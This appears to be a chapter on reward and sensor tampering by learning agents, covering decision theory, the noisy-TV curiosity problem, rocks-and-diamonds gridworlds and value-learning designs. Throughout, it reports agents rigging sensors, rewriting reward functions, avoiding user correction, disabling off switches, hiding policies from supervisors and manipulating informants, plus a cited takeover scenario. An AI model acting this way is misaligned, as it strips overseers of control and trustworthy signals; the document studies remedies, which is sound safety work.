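Ring and Orseau's agents use the box because of what they value. To see how much their decision theory matters, suppose a robot can either work or rig its sensor. Working succeeds with probability 0.6, and the sensor shows the result accurately. Rigging makes the sensor always show success but leaves the task undone. The robot's utility is either the signal (1 if the sensor shows success) or the state of the world (1 if the task is done).

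| | Under EDT | Under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| The robot values the signal | Rigs (1 against 0.6) | Rigs (1 against 0.6) |
| The robot values the world | Works (0.6 against 0) | Works (0.6 against 0) |

As with the tape on the dust sensor, only the robot's values affect its choice, because the choice carries no information about anything upstream.

The same holds for the four agents with the box. They weight each possible observation by ρ(o | ha), its probability given the history h and the action a. Conditioning on the action in this way gives the same result as intervening on it, although the formula looks evidential. Every candidate environment in the calculation is a program that takes the action as input, and choosing an action never makes one program more probable than another. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls such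 models dualistic, meaning that the agent is separate from its environment, which contains no information about the agent except through its actions.

Once the environment contains the agent, some hidden state s may influence both what the agent does and what it observes. According to Everitt and colleagues, the main requirement for a conflict like Newcomb's problem is that P(s | a) ≠ P(s) for some s that the act a does not cause. Subtracting the causal value of an act from its evidential value shows what else a conflict needs. If K stands for the upstream factors, as before, then

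V(A) − U(A) = Σ_K [Pr(K | A) − Pr(K)] · E[u | K, A]

The bracket is zero unless the act is evidence about K. Even then, the difference is zero if the act is worth the same whatever K is. Rigging is worth exactly 1 to the robot that values the signal and 0 to the robot that values the world, whatever the state of the world. News about how hard the work is could change the value of working, but that value always stays between 0 and 1. A correlation between the act and the difficulty of the work therefore cannot make the two theories recommend opposite acts. They can do so only if the act is evidence about an upstream factor that affects what the robot values, and the effect is large enough to reverse the ranking of the acts.

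We can meet these conditions by adding a manager who has read the robot's program. Every afternoon, she predicts whether the robot will rig its sensor that night, and she is right 90% of the time. If she expects rigging, she sends in a crew that finishes the whole task before the robot starts. The robot values the world but cannot tell whether the crew has been there. An evidential robot computes:

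Rig: 0.9

Work: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64

It rigs the sensor, because rigging is a sign that the crew has already done the job. A causal robot starts from a fixed probability p that the crew came. Rigging is worth p and working is worth p + (1 − p) × 0.6, so it works unless it is certain that the crew came. This is Lewis's fault in a tampering robot: the evidential robot values the finished task and leaves it to a crew that its choice did nothing to summon. The conflict arises once the manager's accuracy passes about 71%. (The match with the threshold for the reinforcement-learning agent is an accident of the numbers.)

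The manager can also reverse the verdicts. Suppose the robot values the signal, and the manager disconnects the sensor whenever she expects rigging, which fixes the signal at 0. The evidential robot values rigging at 0.1 and working at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so it works honestly. The causal robot reasons that the sensor is either connected or not, and that rigging beats working if it is connected, so it rigs.

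Such correlations can arise in ordinary situations. Everitt and colleagues mention employers who predict whether their staff are trustworthy, and they note that a predictor of an AI system may have access to the system's source code. Hidden causes inside the agent can also produce these correlations, as in the story of King David. In their own version, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, so petting a kitten is evidence of infection.

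They also find that EDT can mean two things for an agent that acts repeatedly. The agent may treat only its next action as evidence, or its whole future policy. CDT has only one natural extension to a series of choices. A robot that uses EDT and faces the manager every night would therefore need one of the two versions.

### The noisy television

Researchers have built learning agents that seek surprise, and these agents have a weakness that resembles the one Hibbard found in the knowledge-seeking agent. The designers' aim is practical. If a task pays a reward only at the very end, an agent that moves at random may never find it, so designers add a "curiosity" reward for visiting unfamiliar places. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the agent's own failure to predict what happens next:

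r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is the current observation, a the action, x′ the next observation, and φ a simplified description of an image. The less the agent expected the next observation, the larger the reward. Agents trained only on this kind of reward outscored random play in at least 70% of 48 Atari games, perhaps because game designers like to reward players for reaching new things.

The method has a flaw when events are random. Even an agent with a perfect model cannot predict a coin toss, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching coin tosses. Burda and colleagues tested this in a virtual maze of nine rooms, where the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents with only that reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the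 maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random, which slowed learning drastically. After long training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

The agent sees accurately what is on the screen, so the television isn't quite a delusion box. The problem is the reward, which treats unpredictability as a sign of something to learn. The agent causes the surprise it receives by changing the channel, so a causal reasoner with the same reward would change it too. The rule that kept John from expecting better news when he remembered his payments doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the average of an agent's beliefs, and noise can raise expected surprise without changing those beliefs.

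Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, had already fixed the theoretical version. Their agent values information gain, the amount by which an observation changes its probabilities for the candidate environments. Each toss of a fair coin produces one bit of surprise, but an agent that already knows the coin is fair gains no information from the toss.

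*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) surveys several practical approaches to this distinction. One early proposal rewards the agent for prediction errors that shrink over time, which errors about a coin toss never do. Another reduces images to the features the agent can control, but this fails if the agent holds the TV's remote control. Counting visits to each place works in small grids but becomes impractical when almost every observation is unique. Random network distillation trains one network to imitate the output of another whose random weights never change. That output is deterministic, so errors should shrink as places become familiar.

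Even so, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found that random network distillation still rewards an agent for watching the television if its input includes the screen's pixels, because every random picture is a new input. In the same experiment, which used a grid that was partly predictable and partly noise, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error spent 11.2% of its early visits in the predictable region and almost none by step 15,000. Other recent methods do better. For example, the agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) covered every part of a 256 × 256 grid that contained a noisy region.

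*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) replaces the television with a problem simple enough for exact proofs. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and turns off a display, or it can play with the display, which shows random digits and colours. For every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the best policies for an agent rewarded for surprise are exactly those that never inspect. An agent rewarded for information gain inspects if it discounts future gains or adds them up over any finite period. It is indifferent only if it adds up its gains for ever without discounting, because watching without inspecting eventually yields the same two bits on average.

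Rewarding an agent for changes in its beliefs can also go wrong. Viteri and colleagues consider an agent that is equally unsure about four hidden bits, so there are sixteen possible worlds. It can see all four bits at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Suppose its reward is the total amount by which its probabilities rise and fall. Seeing all four bits at once raises the probability of the true world from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to 0, for a total reward of 1.875. Seeing a single bit eliminates half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, for a reward of exactly 1, so seeing three bits in turn gives a reward of 3. The agent therefore gets more reward for learning less, even though every observation is accurate and every belief is justified. Information gain ranks the options correctly, because the agent gains four bits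 from the first option and three from the second.

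## Rocks and diamonds: reward tampering in a gridworld

Ring and Orseau's agents were ideal programs that could rewrite anything they observed. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna study tampering in a world small enough to draw on a sheet of paper. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent moves around a grid of tiles that contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area. It pushes an object by walking into it from the next tile. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so at each time step t the agent receives

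R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

If the agent can't tamper with how this number is produced, its best policy is to push diamonds in and keep rocks out. In one variant of the grid, it can change the rule that computes the reward, which is called reward function tampering. In the other, it can change the information that the rule receives, which is called input tampering. The cleaning robot tampers with its input when it tapes over its dust sensor. Editing the software that turns the sensor's readings into rewards would be reward function tampering.

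### Causal influence diagrams

To find out when an agent has a reason to tamper, the four researchers draw causal influence diagrams. These consist of nodes and arrows, and the arrows never form a loop. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes for the rewards it tries to maximise, and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may causally influence Y. Dotted arrows lead into decisions and show what the agent knows when it decides. If A stands for an action and S for the state of the grid, the diagram for the simple version includes the paths

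A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃

The first move changes where the objects are, and their positions determine the reward at that step and later.

An instrumental goal is something that an agent pursues as a means to reward. The agent must be able to cause it, and it must in turn cause more reward. Influencing X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, meaning a chain of arrows that all point the same way:

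decision → … → X → … → reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a formal version of this rule for problems with a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. Let U be the agent's total reward under an optimal policy. Let U_{X_d} be the total if X alone took the value that some decision d would give it, while nothing else responded to d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

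E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

If no directed path runs through X, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the reward. In either case the two sides are equal, so there is no incentive.

One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. For instance, it might recommend posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. The designers can remove this path to reward by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts could still change opinions as a side effect, because the redesign only removes the incentive to change them as a means to reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies the same path condition to intention, so an agent can intentionally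 cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path between its decision and its utility.

The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow from X to Y means only that X may influence Y. If every state of the grid already earned the maximum reward, for example, the agent would gain nothing by tampering, but the diagram would look the same. *Agent Incentives* calls its rule complete in the sense that, for every diagram with such a path, some choice of probabilities and rewards produces the incentive. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and drawing them requires already knowing the causal structure.

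### Tiles that set the reward

In the variant with reward function tampering, the worth of rocks and diamonds depends on the grid itself. The agent receives

R_t = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ has its own tile and a value of +1 or −1, which flips when the agent stands on that tile. The grid also contains a user. When the agent walks over the user's tile, the user sets θ_diamond to +1 and θ_rock to −1, as the designers intended. The values start out reversed, so the agent earns reward for rocks until it meets the user. Real designers also often start with a flawed reward function, because good ones are hard to write from scratch, and correct it with feedback as the agent learns.

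A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive. In this grid, its optimal policy is to set both values to +1 and then collect rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 at every step, whereas the same two objects would earn 0 under either the initial or the corrected values. The diagram contains the path A₁ → θ₂ → R₂, where θ₂ is the setting after the first move. The designers wanted the agent to earn its reward only by moving the objects.

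Walking around the user to avoid correction also counts as tampering, because it keeps the reward function from becoming what the designers intended. This classification depends on how people interpret the grid. In an ordinary mathematical description of the environment, a parameter tile is a place that affects the reward, like the goal area, and nothing marks it as forbidden.

Later works derive the incentive to tamper for more general agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent with an action, REWIRE, that fixes all its future rewards at a constant value. Under the assumptions of the proof, this action is better for the agent than any course of action without tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that such an agent would need to stop people from switching it off or undoing the change. To avoid discovery, it would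 have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over.

### Fake diamonds

In the variant with input tampering, the agent can see only four tiles, up and to the right of it. The reward function uses the same view and counts the diamonds in the agent's latest observation of the goal area. Two special tiles let the agent falsify this view. Visiting one adds a fake diamond to a visible tile, and visiting the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

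The optimal standard agent gives itself four fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. The corresponding path is A₁ → θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, where O₂ is the observation after the first move and θᴼ₂ is the setting that links observations to the grid's state.

An agent tampers with its input if it pushes the relationship between its observations and the features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are, outside the range that the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but that is normally harmless. If it holds a picture in front of the lens, it is tampering, even though the camera still works properly. An agent can also earn undeserved reward from accurate input if the designers have mistakenly given some state too high a value, but that is a fault in the reward function rather than tampering.

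Sharing a camera with the reward function slightly discourages the agent from tampering, because the agent needs a clear view to navigate. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can falsify that camera's view and still see the grid, which makes tampering more attractive.

As with the tape on the dust sensor, EDT and CDT recommend the same moves in both variants, because the agent's moves are not evidence about anything upstream.

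### Judging the future by the present reward function

One remedy for reward function tampering goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, theoretical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Like Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, the agent scores possible futures with the function it has now. If k is the present time step, the agent no longer maximises

Σ_t R(S_t; θ_t)

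but instead

Σ_t R(S_t; θ_k)

This is current-reward-function optimisation. An agent that currently loses a point for each diamond gains nothing by flipping the diamond tile, because it still scores future diamonds at −1 even after the flip. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a practical version that avoids tampering in a rocks-and-diamonds grid, though it needs some initial tampering-free experience.

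The reward function can still change, for instance when the user corrects it, and the agent then uses the new one to evaluate future outcomes. It might first push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again to make room for diamonds. Such reversals are called time-inconsistency, and an agent can be built either to anticipate them or to ignore them.

The anticipating agent plans backwards from the last time step, predicting what it will do later with the reward function it will have by then. In the grid, it predicts that meeting the user would turn it into a diamond gatherer, which is bad according to its current reward function. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. Its diagram contains the path A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, in which the reward function affects a later action, which in turn affects the states the agent cares about now.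 Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would protect their goals for this reason.

The ignoring agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions by its current reward function, so it has no reason to flip the parameters or avoid the user. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting tile, and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the agent crosses the user's tile on its way to the rocks. It then receives the correction and gathers diamonds instead.

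Suppose the direct route leaves time for one object to spend eight steps in the goal area, while the detour around the user leaves time for six. At the initial setting, each step with a rock there is worth +1 and each step with a diamond is worth −1.

| | Predicted value of the direct route | Predicted value of the detour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating agent | −8 | 6 | Takes the detour and gathers a rock |
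| Ignoring agent | 8 | 6 | Meets the user and gathers a diamond |

The ignoring agent does what the designers want because its prediction is wrong. At first it predicts that it will earn reward from a rock, and it changes its plan only when the user changes its reward function.

An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), had favoured the anticipating design. It concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. The paper strengthens Hibbard's proof, which covered only one optimal policy, by showing that essentially all of such an agent's optimal policies leave it unmodified. To illustrate what can happen otherwise, it describes a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to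 redefine its utility as 1 in every situation.

An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification is a risk for another reason, which *The Veto Variable* (2026), summarizing the 2016 result, identifies as indifference. The ignoring agent in the grid would walk over a parameter tile as readily as over the user's tile if it lay on the shortest route. However, "harmless" in the 2016 paper means harmless to the agent's current goal. If the designers mistakenly gave the anticipating agent the goal of gathering rocks, it would preserve that goal. Which agent is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes to the reward function or about losing the ability to correct it.

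Both designs also assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on future settings of the reward function. For the anticipating agent, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

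Some common learning algorithms already seem to behave like the ignoring agent. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose chosen actions may change before they take effect, for example because a supervisor steps in. An algorithm called Q-learning rates each action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action a′ in the next situation s′:

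Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)]

The formula leaves out what a supervisor might do in s′, so Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best without a supervisor and gives the agent no incentive to evade one. The Sarsa algorithm replaces the maximum with the value of a particular next action. If Sarsa uses the action that the agent's own policy picked, it ignores the supervisor too. But if it uses the action that actually happened, interruptions lower the agent's estimates, which gives the agent an incentive to avoid them, for instance by disabling an off switch. Methods that try out whole policies and keep the most rewarding ones also create this incentive, as well as an incentive to disguise the policy from the supervisor.

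Ignoring interference has a drawback, since damage to the agent's body can also change its actions. A robot trained by Q-learning would not learn to avoid situations that break its arm. Based on this work, the reward tampering paper suggests that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of Sarsa may naturally anticipate them.

### Rewarding histories or beliefs

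Scoring the future by the present reward function doesn't solve the problem of fake diamonds, because that function counts the diamonds in view and counts four fakes as four diamonds. A remedy for input tampering has to change what the function takes into account.

A history-based reward function takes the full record of the agent's actions and observations as input. In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent can do its task by stepping up once, stepping right once and then stopping. A reward function that gives reward only while the agent has followed exactly this sequence never rewards a fake. More generally, whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, some history-based reward function avoids the problem.

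This guarantee has little practical use. Designers who could write such a function would already know the solution, so they could program it directly instead of using reinforcement learning. They need a function that detects success however the agent achieves it, and detects every way of faking success. History-based rewards cannot prevent reward function tampering either, because the original function can no longer reduce the agent's reward once a new one has replaced it. The designers would still have to combine history-based rewards with a remedy such as current-reward-function optimisation.

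Belief-based rewards depend on what the agent believes about the state of the world. They develop Hibbard's idea of computing utility from a learned model. Many agents keep a belief state, a summary of the past that they use to predict their next observations. An agent with four pictures on its lens can predict that they will vanish if it tries to add another. It needs to keep track of where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see afterwards. The agent therefore has a reason to represent the real diamonds in its belief state, and a reward function based on that state can reward it for those alone.

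But the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models but kept the same reward function, the function would start to encourage the opposite behaviour even though the world hadn't changed, which is another case of time-inconsistency. An agent that anticipates the switch may resist further training to preserve its old model, while an agent that ignores the switch has no such incentive. A reward function that misinterprets some belief states also gives the agent an incentive to enter those states.

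The agent's beliefs must also contain the right information. If the agent can never observe anything that reveals whether a diamond is in the goal area, its belief state won't reveal it either. Opryshko and colleagues found a related limit in a simulated garden where standing in a bucket makes every plant look watered. Their method worked there only with a world model that tracked the real plants. History-based rewards can express every task that belief-based rewards can, since a belief state only summarises the history. The advantage of belief-based rewards is that the summary is shorter and already contains everything the agent uses to plan.

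Combining belief-based rewards with the ignoring version of current-reward-function optimisation removes the incentive for both kinds of tampering, if the assumptions hold. Two other designs have the agent learn the intended reward function, or use the one that people would have given it if it had followed a safe policy. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes the remedies as removing causal links so that no instrumental control incentive remains. History-based rewards are an exception, because they leave the links in place but remove the benefit of tampering. None of these remedies helps designers write a good reward function.

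### Utility functions and outcome principles

The reward tampering paper includes a brief remark about decision theory. It describes current-reward-function optimisation as a change to the utility function, and it treats anticipating and ignoring as two different "outcome principles", or ways of predicting which states will follow. In the formulas for EDT and CDT, with K for upstream factors and C for downstream ones, each design choice changes a different term:

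| Design choice | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| Using current-reward, history-based or belief-based scoring | The utility, u(K, C, A) |
| Ignoring later changes of goal | The downstream probabilities, Pr(C \| K, A) |
| Choosing between EDT and CDT | The upstream probabilities, Pr(K \| A) or Pr(K) |

The remedies can therefore change what the agent predicts as well as what it values. The anticipating and ignoring agents start with the same utility function but choose different routes because they predict different consequences. In that respect, switching between them resembles switching between decision theories. But the agent's later actions are causally affected by its present move, and EDT and CDT treat such effects identically. An EDT or CDT agent with accurate beliefs about the user would value the direct route at −8 and take the detour. Either theory would lead to the ignoring agent's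 choice only if the agent also made a false assumption about its own future behaviour.

The choice between EDT and CDT also matters because the rule about directed paths assumes that agents reason causally. MacDermott and colleagues point out that earlier work on incentives analysed agents that use CDT, and that agents with other decision theories will face different incentives. In Newcomb's problem, for example, no directed path leads from the player's choice to the prediction, so the rule implies that the player has no reason to choose with the prediction in mind. An evidential player does so anyway, and gives up $1,000 because doing so is evidence of a favourable prediction.

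Something similar could happen in the grid. Take the ignoring agent, which has no causal reason to step on a parameter tile. Before the run, the designers predict whether it will step on one, and they are right 90% of the time. If they expect it to, they put an extra rock in a corner of the goal area that the agent cannot see. By the agent's present reward function, the rock will be worth 1 point at each of ten steps, while visiting the tile wastes time worth 2 points. Leaving out the rewards that don't depend on the visit, an evidential agent computes:

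Visit the tile: 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

Stay away: 0.1 × 10 = 1

The evidential agent visits the tile and flips a parameter, even though the flip has no value by its current standards. A causal agent stays away, because the visit doesn't affect whether the rock is there and loses 2 points either way. The diagram would have shown that the evidential agent had no incentive to influence the parameter, which would have been correct for a causal agent. For an evidential agent, we must also check for common causes that link its moves to something it values.

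## Agents that influence what they learn about their goal

Designers who can't write a good reward function could have the agent infer its goal from rewards or from what people say. But an agent that can influence this evidence may make it favor a goal that is easy to achieve.

Suppose a robot in a workshop doesn't know which of two jobs to do. It can ask either Ann or Ben, and it will adopt whatever job that person names. Ann would tell it to sweep the floor, which is easy and would be worth 10 to it. Ben would tell it to scrub the machines, which is slow and would be worth 2. The robot already knows what each of them would say. If it judges its options by the goal it will have after asking, asking Ann is worth 10 and asking Ben is worth 2, so it asks Ann. It learns nothing from her answer, but asking her gives it the goal that is worth more.

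Now suppose the owner chose the job yesterday and wrote it on a slip of paper the robot can't see. The robot thinks both jobs are equally likely, and because it can predict both answers, it would learn nothing from either. Sweeping is worth ½ × 10 = 5 and scrubbing is worth ½ × 2 = 1. The robot should sweep no matter whom it asks, and it has no reason to prefer asking Ann.

### Cake or death

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) lists other ways to get a convenient answer. An agent could wait until people are tired, ask leading questions, bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and give the answer itself.

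He illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, a choice taken from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. The agent considers both goals equally likely, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask which goal is correct, causing three deaths is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 and baking a cake is worth ½. If it asks without knowing what the answer will be, it expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it has worked out that the answer would be "cake", asking is worth only 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask and kills three people.

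The agent knows what it would learn but hasn't changed its goal to match. Armstrong therefore proposes a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". If P(u) is the present probability that u is the correct goal and P′(u) is the probability after an act a, then every act must satisfy

E[P′(u) | a] = P(u)

This is the principle that the expected posterior equals the prior, applied to goals. If an agent obeys it and foresees that the answer will be "cake", the agent must already value cakes.

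The rule isn't strong enough on its own. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to do the easy thing and earn ½ × 3 = 1.5. If it knows a reliable informant would name the harder goal as correct, it expects only 1 from asking, so it avoids the informant. Asking leaves the overall probability of each goal at one half, but it lowers the probability that cake is correct, given that cake is easy, from one half to zero. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold conditional on every fact. He acknowledges that this may be too strict to be useful, and that it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies it.

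### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter use a similar idea in a design called value reinforcement learning, in which reward is evidence about the goal rather than the goal itself. A referee with an unknown utility function u* observes the world state s and sends the reward u*(s). The agent may have altered its sensor, so the reward r it receives can differ from the one the referee sent. In this simple model, the agent takes one action and receives one reward.

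The agent has two belief distributions. The first, B, predicts events: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of receiving reward r in that state. The second, C, is about the goal. It assigns a probability C(u) to each candidate utility function, and from these the agent calculates how likely an honest reward of r would be:

C(r | s) = the sum of C(u) over every u with u(s) = r

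Only B takes tampering into account. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, B(1 | s) is 1, but C(1 | s) is just the total probability of the utility functions that give that state a value of 1. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

This formula alone doesn't discourage tampering. After receiving r, the agent keeps only the utility functions for which u(s) = r, so it always expects a utility of r. It therefore ranks actions in the same order as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

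Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's actions. An action a is permitted only if, for every reward r and every state s,

B(s | a) > 0 ⟹ B(r | s) = C(r | s)

In every state that the action might lead to, the rewards the agent expects to receive must have the same probabilities as honest rewards.

They give the example of a chess program that assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values losing at +1. Both value a neutral position at 0. Without the restriction, the program loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. Only the less likely utility function gives a loss the value 1, so the program becomes certain that this function is correct and that it has done well. The restriction forbids this plan because B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is 1/3. With an accurate sensor, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3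 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

For permitted actions, we can replace B(r | s) with C(r | s) in the value formula. The beliefs about u then average out to the prior C(u), which leaves

V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The formula no longer includes the reward, so the agent gains nothing by choosing favorable evidence. It can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Someone should become convinced that there is milk inside when they see it, not when they decide to look.

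The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, but they must make C agree with B wherever the sensor has not been tampered with. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out C from a few states that are known to be free of tampering. Two such states were enough in a simulation with ten candidate utility functions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend the method to agents that act repeatedly.

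The restriction also has loopholes. If the chess program considered both utility functions equally likely, the restriction would allow it to use a sensor that swapped 1 and −1. Each reading would still have a probability of one half, but the program would draw the wrong conclusion every time. Everitt and Hutter say this swap is also permitted in their own example, but there it would raise the probability of a 1 from 1/3 to 2/3, which breaks their rule. The candidate goals may also include the displayed reward itself. This candidate fits every reward the agent could receive, whether or not the agent has tampered with its sensor, so the method is safe only if the designers exclude it or give it a low enough prior probability.

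### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that pursue a goal while they are still learning it. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child's reward is 10, and if it is "doctor", the reward is 1. The child's opportunity to manipulate the outcome depends on what the parents are likely to say:

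| What the parents would say | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | Riggable |

Learning is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is. The agent's actions can reveal facts about the environment but don't affect which reward function is correct. For example, if both parents agree, the child learns the same answer by asking either one.

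Learning is unriggable if the agent cannot change, on average, the reward function it will end up with. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and e(h) the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. Learning is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π, and if this remains true from any point partway through.

All uninfluenceable learning is unriggable, but some unriggable learning can be influenced. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the learning is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, the career depends on which one the child asks, so no earlier fact about the family could have settled it.

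Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same probabilities for every observation and the same average reward function after every history. The counterpart may involve strange goals. In one version for the child, if both parents would say "banker", the true reward function is 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* adds that the uninfluenceable version stays stable when the agent gets extra information, while the original may become riggable. For example, a child who overhears that the mother favours banking and the father medicine can rig the outcome.

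Unriggable learning also allows a kind of cheating. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if its side loses instead. The chance that it will want white to win is one half whether or not it switches, so the learning is unriggable. The agent switches because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The swapped chess sensor is another example, since it also reverses what the agent learns without changing the average.

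Riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a sure loss. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career turns out to be right. The child expects 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her and 1 from asking the father, so it asks her. Yet asking the father scores higher under either fixed reward function, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's.

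Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent whose learning is unriggable never makes such a sacrifice. If its learning is riggable, some reassignment of the reward functions to the possible answers would lead it to make one. A particular riggable learner may therefore never accept a guaranteed loss with its current goals, but it would with some others.

They also trained agents by Q-learning in a small grid where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. One agent knew that the mother would say "banker", but it still made a detour to ask her before collecting a pile of money, because its goal would change only once it had heard the answer. It finished with 9.5, when going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. Another agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided them, stayed undecided between the two goals and took the money, which it valued at 4.9. Under the doctor's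 reward function it scored −0.1, but it could have scored 0.9 by fetching a stethoscope.

### Direct learning and counterfactual rewards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes two designs that make learning uninfluenceable. In one, direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and everything its users provide as evidence about it. The agent cannot change that fact, so its only reason to influence the evidence is to make the evidence more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

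To interpret the evidence, the agent needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of each piece of user data D for every possible intended reward function R*, state s and action a:

P(D | R*, s, a)

The agent never observes R*, so it cannot learn these probabilities from experience, and the designers have to supply them. The designers might assume that users act fairly rationally in pursuing what they want, but that assumption doesn't describe data that the agent has corrupted. If the likelihood is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An agent that seeks better evidence can also cause harm, for instance by forcibly interrogating a user to find out what she prefers.

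The other design uses a counterfactual reward function, the one the agent would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function in an envelope. If the agent's goal is whatever someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't influence the goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. The designers can prevent this by specifying what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message inside, but the message is not evidence about its goal.

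For an environment μ and a safe policy π_safe, the probability of a reward function R is

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π_safe, μ) · P(R | h)

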